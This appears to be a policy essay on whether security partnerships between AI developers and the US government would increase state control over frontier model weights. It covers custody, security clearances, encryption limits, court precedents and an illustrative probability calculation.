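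A developer can slow copying by limiting how fast data may leave a building. Limiting the outgoing connection to about 1.7 megabits per second would make a 1-terabyte copy take 55 days. That would still allow tens of thousands of words per second, which is probably enough for a small site where officials use a model to write reports or analyze documents. It would be far too slow for a data center serving the public.

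A limit like this works against remote thieves but much less well against the people who run the building, who can change the setting or carry the file out on a pocket-sized drive.

### Why can a court return a mill but not a copy?

When Truman returned the steel mills, their owners could see that they had control again, because a mill is in one place and the government can't be running it while the company is.

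If the government copies a developer's weights, the developer still has its model but can no longer decide who else uses it. To restore that control, a court would have to order officials to delete every copy they made, including backups, and every altered version, not just return a file. Officials might also have trained another model on the original's answers, and that model would keep some of the original's abilities without containing its weights.

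A court could make officials swear that they had deleted every copy, and punish them if someone proved they had lied. It could also have an expert examine the machines that officials admitted using, but that couldn't rule out a copy somewhere else. If the machines were on a classified network, the developer's own expert would normally need a security clearance to examine them, and the executive branch decides who gets one.

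An order to delete the copy would still do some good. Officials who secretly kept it would have to hide it from colleagues, auditors and later administrations, so they could hardly use it across a whole department. Secrecy would be much less of a problem for a small group that wanted a model for one operation.

### How much custody does each partnership give?

Advice and threat warnings give the government no custody. The NSA can tell a developer that foreign spies are interested in one of its engineers without touching a server. Monitoring brings the government slightly closer to custody if the agency installs its own equipment on the developer's network, because officials could use it to learn where the weights are.

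Security clearances and vetting can give the government a say in who handles a model's weights without giving it a copy. Allard thinks the government could require clearances for some kinds of AI work and grant exemptions to companies it prefers. A strict clearance rule could shut out foreign researchers, much as an export control on weights could.

At a government-accredited site, officials approve the building, the network and the security rules, but a private company may own and run the machines. Anthropic's Claude Gov models, built for national security customers, are a partial example. Anthropic designed them to handle classified material, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers*, and Anthropic had earlier arranged with the software company Palantir to offer Claude to the government through Amazon's cloud. Under such an arrangement, the cloud company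 has physical control of the machines, and an official who wanted a copy of the model file might have to ask that company for one.

Even so, the developer can lose much of its control at such a site. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the Pentagon first claimed Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, then dropped the claim. The D.C. Circuit relied instead on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. If Anthropic could not alter the running model, its influence came from its contract, the behavior it had trained into Claude, and the Pentagon's wish for newer versions.

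Anthropic had considerable influence over the Pentagon's use of Claude, even though the model was running on classified networks in February 2026. The Pentagon still felt it needed Anthropic's agreement, and it ended up removing Claude. A government can run a model on its own networks and still depend on the company that supplies it. The case would have been a better test of physical custody if officials had held an unencrypted copy of the model and employed people who could retrain it.

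Governments have the most physical custody of a model when it runs in a government data center. The clearest public example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. OpenAI agreed to deploy one of its reasoning models there for three national laboratories to share, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative with an armed escort brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to a Vox report quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

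By August the laboratory was running o3 on a classified network. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that the model now has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons. The laboratory says it always planned to move Venado to a secure network, so officials did not go beyond what they had agreed. But a developer can see much less of how its model is used on a classified network.

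Los Alamos did not say in its announcement who can copy the weights or who holds the keys. A private contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the Energy Department, so an official who wanted to misuse the model might need the contractor's help. But the contractor would have reason to cooperate, since it depends on the department for its business.

### Who decides which staff get clearances?

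The leading case on security clearances began in 1983, when the Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a facility in Bremerton, Washington, that serviced nuclear-armed Trident submarines. The Navy denied it because of his criminal record, his failure to disclose two convictions and his past drinking problems. He needed the clearance for his job, so the Navy dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals.

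In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying Thomas Egan a security clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". The government may grant one only when that is clearly consistent with national security. Officials have to predict how a person will behave, and they may refuse someone who has done nothing wrong, for example because he has close relatives in a hostile country. Blackmun thought outsiders were poorly placed to second-guess such predictions.

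He also wrote that the president's authority over national security information comes mainly from the Constitution and does not depend on Congress. But he added that courts are reluctant to intrude on military and security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Fisher (2009) argues in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* that the case was originally about what Congress intended in a statute, and that officials often cite it to support presidential powers much broader than the Court needed to consider.

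Lower courts have mostly read *Egan* broadly. In *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*, a 2024 D.C. Circuit case, an FBI employee claimed that the bureau had revoked his clearance because of his race, national origin and speech. The bureau said he had failed three polygraph tests. Judge Katsas, who later wrote the ruling against Anthropic, held that *Egan* barred the court from considering even the constitutional claims. National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* describes an earlier case in which another federal appeals court applied *Egan* to a CIA applicant. The agency had stopped processing his application after a psychological evaluation but said it had never formally denied him a clearance.

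The limits of this discretion are now in dispute. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. That December a judge ordered the government to restore it and called the revocation retribution, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance* (2025). The D.C. Circuit heard the government's appeal in May 2026. Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reports that Zaid's lawyer argued courts could review this case because the president had made the decision himself, without an investigation or individual assessment.

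The same judges heard a related case about law firms that day. One judge asked whether a future president could revoke the security clearance of every lawyer who had represented a Republican. The government's lawyer agreed that no court could review such a decision and said the remedies were impeachment, elections and a change in the law, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. Truman's lawyer had made a similar argument about the seizure of the steel mills.

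*Egan* does not let the president decide who may work on a private company's own files. A developer's weights are not normally classified, so an engineer needs no clearance to handle them in the company's own building. That changes if the company agrees that only cleared staff may touch its best models, or moves those models to a classified site. An engineer who objected to an unauthorized use could then lose her clearance and be locked out of the building. She would have trouble proving why she lost it, and a court might refuse to hear her case.

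The government can also pressure the company through its executives' security clearances. According to National Law Review, a company may become ineligible for classified work if an executive loses a clearance. A developer that had put its most valuable model inside a classified program would have a strong reason to avoid losing that eligibility.

Congress could reduce this power by requiring agencies to give reasons for clearance decisions about developers' staff and letting a court review those decisions. *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II* quotes the D.C. Circuit's observation in Lee's case that Congress had not tried to restrict clearance decisions or make them reviewable. A president might challenge such a law as an intrusion on his constitutional authority, but Blackmun's exception would help Congress defend it.

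### Can a developer keep some control over a copy?

A partnership can give officials a copy of the model's weights without letting them use it however they like. The developer could encrypt the weights and split the key with the government, so that both would have to take part to load the model. It could also make the key expire every month, so that the model would stop working unless the developer renewed the key.

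Split keys protect a stored file well, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to run them. Some chips keep data encrypted in memory and release it only to approved software, which makes copying much harder. But researchers with physical access to machines have broken such protections, and a government that runs the data center has unlimited physical access. The protection would probably stop a curious technician but might only delay an intelligence agency with its own hardware experts.

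A log of every use and every copy can help if it goes automatically to someone outside the government's control, but it is of little use if it stays in a building run by the people breaking the rules. The government would probably resist sending a company detailed records from a classified network, since they could reveal what government spies were working on. An independent inspector with a security clearance could read them instead, but the executive could try to revoke that clearance.

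Contracts can forbid officials from copying a model, retraining it or using it for a new purpose. They can also name the people who may authorize each use, and require the government to return or destroy its copy when the partnership ends. A contract can't physically stop officials from breaking these terms, but it gives a cautious official a reason to refuse an order to break them, and gives the company a legal claim if the official obeys.

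The government also has a reasonable objection to some of these limits, because a military that relies on a model will not want a supplier that can switch it off during a war. The September ruling against Anthropic may make this disagreement worse. If training a model to refuse some tasks counts as manipulating it, officials could argue that a key the company can withhold is an even clearer supply-chain risk. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, so that reading may not last. For now, if a developer asks for a remote veto, the Pentagon might cite it as grounds for excluding the company.

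Technical limits therefore work best when both sides want them and neither controls all the equipment. They would be much weaker at a site where the government owned the building, employed the staff and controlled access.

### How long does a copy stay useful?

A government that takes a model but loses the company behind it has a model that will soon be outdated. Schneier on Security describes frontier models as expensive to train and likely to lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. Allard expects a model the government takes by force to fall behind the best closed models within a quarter, and he thinks hobbyists might be running something better at home within a year.

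Los Alamos described o3 as OpenAI's latest reasoning model in August 2025. By November 2026, the weights delivered to the laboratory in briefcases were about 18 months old. The laboratory can keep running them for as long as its chips last, but it needs OpenAI's cooperation to get a newer model.

How much this matters depends on what the government wants the model for. In cyber conflict, where defenders keep fixing the flaws that older models can find, a model a year out of date may be a serious handicap. Allard accepts that for some other military purposes, reliability matters more than having the newest system. A model that can search millions of intercepted messages can still do so after a competitor releases a better one.

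An official who plans to use a model for a single operation may need it for only a few days. The operation would be over before the engineers had resigned and the model had fallen behind newer ones.

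## How much control would a security partnership add to powers the state already has?

A government that holds a copy of a model can misuse it much faster than one that must first demand it from the developer. The "anyway" argument could still be right if misuse is unlikely, or if the government would get the model in most emergencies whatever the developer had agreed to. Testing the argument requires comparing what the government could get with and without a security partnership. The best-known writers mostly argue about whether the state will take control, which is only part of that comparison.

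### Who expects the state to take control?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most prominent forecast in 2024, in "IV. The Project", part of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to have some kind of project on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, by 2027 or 2028. He compared Washington's attitude to the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when few officials took the threat seriously. Within weeks, the country shut down and Congress spent trillions of dollars.

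He expected the developers to merge more or less "voluntarily" into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, without the government necessarily taking ownership of them. The venture would deal with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does.

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, but he also thinks a lot depends on how the government gets involved. He wants it to start early, because spies may already have stolen the weights if it waits until the last minute. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials this time. So he would accept that state control is coming and still think the terms of a partnership matter.

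His forecast has had mixed results. Dubach checked it in May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found no merger of developers, no trillions of dollars from Congress and no use of the Defense Production Act for a government project. Some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the government might use the Defense Production Act, without nationalizing a company, to take up so much computing power that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model. Under the Commerce Department's current rules, it could do this only if there were a real supply problem. It would gain control over future training but would not get the weights of existing models.

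Allard thinks the current text of the act matters less than the government's ability to change it. He treats the president and Congress as one actor, which they often are not. According to 80,000 Hours, Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections. If President Trump asked the new Congress for power to seize frontier models, he would need at least 33 Democratic votes in the House and, to overcome a filibuster, 16 in the Senate. He might get them during a war, but probably not in a dispute with one company.

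Allard also argues that the government could gain control without new laws by waiting for automation to erode the researchers' leverage. He calls this "nationalization by patience" and thinks it may be the most likely outcome in the long run. If he is right, a developer without a partnership will gradually become easier to coerce, so a partnership will add less to the state's existing power.

The Cairo Review argues that soft nationalization, in which the state gains control step by step while companies stay private, is already underway. The steps include security requirements, clearances and secure facilities for selected models. A security partnership would consist of much the same measures, so if the state does gain control this way, the partnership would be one of the steps that add to its control.

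### Who thinks the route matters?

Some writers reject the forecast that governments would take control of frontier AI anyway. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that every tank depends on electricity, yet the government never ran a secret project to control electricity. Governments mostly buy explosives, steel and computers from private companies, because large-scale nationalization is expensive and they can keep their secrets without it. This is a good reason to be careful with comparisons to the atomic bomb. But Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, so a government can be content to buy from private companies for decades and still want control in a crisis.

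*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that a story about inevitable national-security control makes that control more likely. The argument that governments would gain control anyway could have the same effect. A developer that believes resistance is pointless may put its weights in a government building, which would make resistance difficult. Aschenbrenner could answer that officials will react to what the models can do, regardless of what anyone writes about them. That is probably true of officials, but the developer still has to decide what to sign, and the argument could influence that decision.

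Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds the overall answer very unclear, but its tentative guess is that centralizing would be bad because it would concentrate power. The effects it lists include closer integration with the US government and less access to advanced AI for the rest of the world. But a single project has less to defend and might be easier to secure.

A partnership need not centralize anything, since several developers could each have one. But if they all kept their best models at government sites, officials could access every leading model, even if the companies nominally remained competitors. A developer's refusal to help with an abuse would then have less effect, because officials could use a rival's model instead.

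Other writers disagree about whether government control would be bad. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats calls for central management as a habitual response to every major technology. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project might become a world government, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to lead it, under a time-limited interim arrangement, than for a private company to do so.

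Ackerman would presumably welcome some of the control that worries R Street, but they could still agree on how much control a partnership adds.

### Comparing control with and without a partnership

One can put the comparison as a sum. For each scenario, take the probability that it happens and multiply it by the difference a partnership would make to government control. Then add up the results:

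Added control = sum of [probability of scenario × (control with partnership − control without partnership)]

"Control" here means the chance that officials will be able to run a developer's best model for their own purposes without the developer's consent. A different definition, such as the power to block a release, would need different estimates.

The table uses three scenarios over, say, the next ten years. All the probabilities and levels of control are invented to show how the calculation works.

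| Scenario | Probability | Control with partnership | Control without | Added control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War, with new legislation | 5% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.005 |
| Contested executive demand | 20% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.060 |
| Unlawful seizure by a faction | 2% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.010 |
| Total | | | | 0.075 |

In the war scenario, Congress passes a law that lets the president take frontier models. The "anyway" argument works well here because the government will probably get the model with or without the partnership, so the partnership adds only 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005.

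In the contested scenario, the president wants a model, the developer refuses and the law is unclear. Anthropic faced something similar in February 2026, when defense officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act against it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Under a partnership, the government may already have a working copy of the model, whereas without one the developer has time to go to court and its staff may refuse to send it. This scenario contributes 0.06 to the total, or 80 percent of it.

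In the last scenario, a faction inside the government ignores the law. Without a partnership, it might still get a model by raiding a data center. But if a partnership keeps the weights and keys at a government site, the faction may only need to win over or replace a few people.

Across the three scenarios, the chance that officials gain unwanted control is about 11 percent without a partnership and 18 percent with one. On these numbers, the war scenario accounts for only a fifteenth of the increase, so considering only a major war would miss most of the risk a partnership adds.

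### What if the numbers are wrong?

A higher probability of war would not make the "anyway" argument succeed. If war with new legislation had a 30 percent chance, it would add 0.03 and the total would rise to 0.10. The argument holds only if the partnership makes little difference in the other scenarios, however likely war is.

A defender can make a better case by disputing the contested scenario and arguing that a company under enough pressure nearly always gives in, so the probability of control without a partnership should be 0.55, not 0.3. The scenario would then add only 0.01, and the total would drop to 0.025.

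Some evidence supports this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* notes that neither of the supply-chain laws behind Hegseth's threat authorized him to make other companies stop doing business with Anthropic. Several defense contractors began moving to other AI suppliers anyway. Officials can therefore hurt a developer without clear legal authority. But the Pentagon didn't get Claude on the terms it wanted, so 0.55 looks high for a company as strong as Anthropic. It might be reasonable for a small developer that depends on defense contracts.

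The type of partnership matters at least as much. If the government only shares warnings and helps vet staff, while the developer keeps every copy and key, control with a partnership might be 0.86 in the war, 0.32 in the contested demand and 0.22 in the unlawful seizure. The total would be about 0.005, so the "anyway" conclusion would be nearly right about this partnership, mainly because the government would have gained so little from it.

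The sum also treats every kind of control as equally serious. A faction that had a frontier model and no intention of obeying courts or elections could do far more damage than an agency that wins a contract dispute. If we count the faction's control as six times as bad, the unlawful seizure matters as much as the contested demand, even though it is a tenth as likely. Anyone who fears a coup more than Pentagon overreach has most reason to worry about who could get access to the model's weights.

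### Would a partnership make coercion less likely?

So far each scenario has had the same probability with and without a partnership. That is unrealistic, because a government that can already use secure models has less reason to threaten anyone. According to the Cairo Review, outright nationalization would probably become a serious option only after a crisis, or after milder arrangements fail to give the government what it wants. A partnership that works could prevent that failure.

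This effect could be large. If a partnership cut the chance of a contested demand from 20 to 10 percent, that would offset the doubling of control in that scenario, because 0.10 × 0.6 equals 0.20 × 0.3. The total control added by the partnership would fall from 0.075 to 0.015. If the chance fell to 7.5 percent, the partnership would add no control.

But a demand can also become less likely because the government no longer has to make one. A developer might drop its limits on surveillance to keep the partnership friendly, and officials would then get everything they wanted with the developer's consent. This would count as less coercion in the sum, even though citizens who had relied on the developer to refuse would be no safer.

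A partnership can also make coercion more likely by making the government dependent on a model. The same Cairo Review article predicts that if frontier models become central to military work, the state will demand guaranteed access and the right to override the developer. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, notes that before Hegseth's ultimatum Claude was the only frontier AI tool available in classified settings, which made it very valuable to the Pentagon. The military was fighting over contract terms that would not have existed if it had never used Claude.

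Defense contractors are an older example. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Trump dictated that the contractors stop buying back their own shares and limit their chief executives' pay. A company that gets most of its revenue from the government can't easily refuse such demands.

If dependence raised the chance of a contested demand from 20 to 30 percent, the total would rise to 0.135, nearly twice the original figure.

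A supporter of partnerships could reply that the Pentagon came to depend on Claude by buying it, and that the government can help guard a model it never uses. Staying away from government would not have protected Anthropic in June 2026, because the export control letter concerned models the company was selling to the public. The reply seems right for warnings, vetting and practice attacks, but it is less convincing for a secure government data center, because officials who pay tens of millions or billions of dollars to house a model will probably want to use it.

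A developer could reduce the danger by insisting that agencies use several suppliers, because a government with alternatives has less need to force any one company to cooperate. But those alternatives also make a company's refusal on principle less effective, as the Pentagon's quick deal with OpenAI in February showed.

### Could a partnership come with legal limits?

Emergency powers give the president broad discretion. A partnership could be narrower if Congress wrote its rules in advance, with the same kinds of limits it could put in a seizure law. If those rules lowered the government's control in a contested demand from 0.6 to 0.4, the total would fall by more than half, to 0.035.

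The Center for American Progress argues that the country needs laws because a developer's terms of service are unlikely to restrain the government. The legal limits in a partnership might therefore protect the public better than a developer's policy does now.

80,000 Hours suggests that the new Congress could pass them by attaching them to a bill the president can hardly veto, such as the annual defense bill. A stand-alone law would be harder, because overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks another shocking AI incident could soon make lawmakers 10 or 100 times more willing to act. He wants people to draft good legislation before that happens, because lawmakers who know little about AI would then be writing rules for an angry public.

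Legislation could backfire, though, because under *Youngstown* the president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized his actions. A law that let agencies hold weights "for security purposes" might give him an argument for using them that he does not have now, especially if the law's limits were vague. To prevent this, Congress would have to say explicitly that permission to guard a model does not include permission to run, copy or retrain it.

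Even a well-drafted law would do little against a faction that was prepared to break it, though it could make honest officials more likely to refuse or raise the alarm. If the weights were in a government building, stopping the faction would depend on those officials, whereas a company that held its own keys could stop it directly.

The executive branch offered the partnerships available in 2026 through memorandums, contracts and voluntary agreements. A later president can rewrite most of these without Congress's approval. A developer that signed now in the hope of statutory protection would hand over custody before any statutory limits were in place.

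### What if refusing help lets a foreign state in?

A developer that turns down a partnership keeps more independence from the government, but China may steal its model. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably cannot protect its weights once Chinese intelligence makes stealing them its top priority. China would not need a court order to take the weights, and an election would not make it return them.

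The calculation for government control leaves out theft, which can be estimated separately, again with invented numbers. Suppose a developer working alone has a 30 percent chance of losing its best weights to a foreign state, and moving them to a government data center cuts this to 10 percent. The partnership then lowers the chance of theft by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of unwanted government control by 7.5 points. On these numbers, it does more good than harm unless one thinks unwanted control is more than about 2.7 times as bad as theft.

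That comparison leaves out the option of accepting some kinds of help and refusing others. If warnings and vetting alone cut the risk of theft to 22 percent while adding only 0.005 of control, almost anyone would find them worth having. Moving the weights to the government site as well would cut the risk of theft by another 0.12 but add another 0.07 of control, so whether to take that further step is a much closer call.

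The benefit might also be smaller. Some of the experts RAND interviewed doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state. If the government site cut the risk of theft from 22 to just 20 percent, it would be worth the added control only to someone who thought theft was at least 3.5 times as bad. A site that stored several developers' models would also be an unusually attractive target, and one corrupt insider could do more damage there than at any single company.

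Congress could try to improve the security of frontier AI without the government taking custody of it. Wiblin suggests a law requiring companies to fix their security before training more powerful models. This would ease the competitive pressure that Nevo blames for weak security. But developers would still need some government help, because a law cannot give them secret intelligence about planned attacks.

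Theft could also increase the government's control. Aschenbrenner thinks the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated American developers might set off a government takeover. If refusing a partnership raised the chance of war and new legislation from 5 to 15 percent, the original total of 0.075 would become −0.01, meaning that a developer that refused help to stay independent would be slightly more likely to lose control of its model.

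A critic of partnerships can accept that arithmetic and still prefer to refuse. Congress would have debated the new law in public and could have attached limits to it, while a president might misuse a copy in custody without asking anyone. The critic could also question why a theft would triple the chance of such a law, since governments sometimes keep thefts secret and lawmakers might respond by requiring better security. The 15 percent is invented, like the other figures, but a developer that ignores the possibility is assuming that a major theft would not change American politics.
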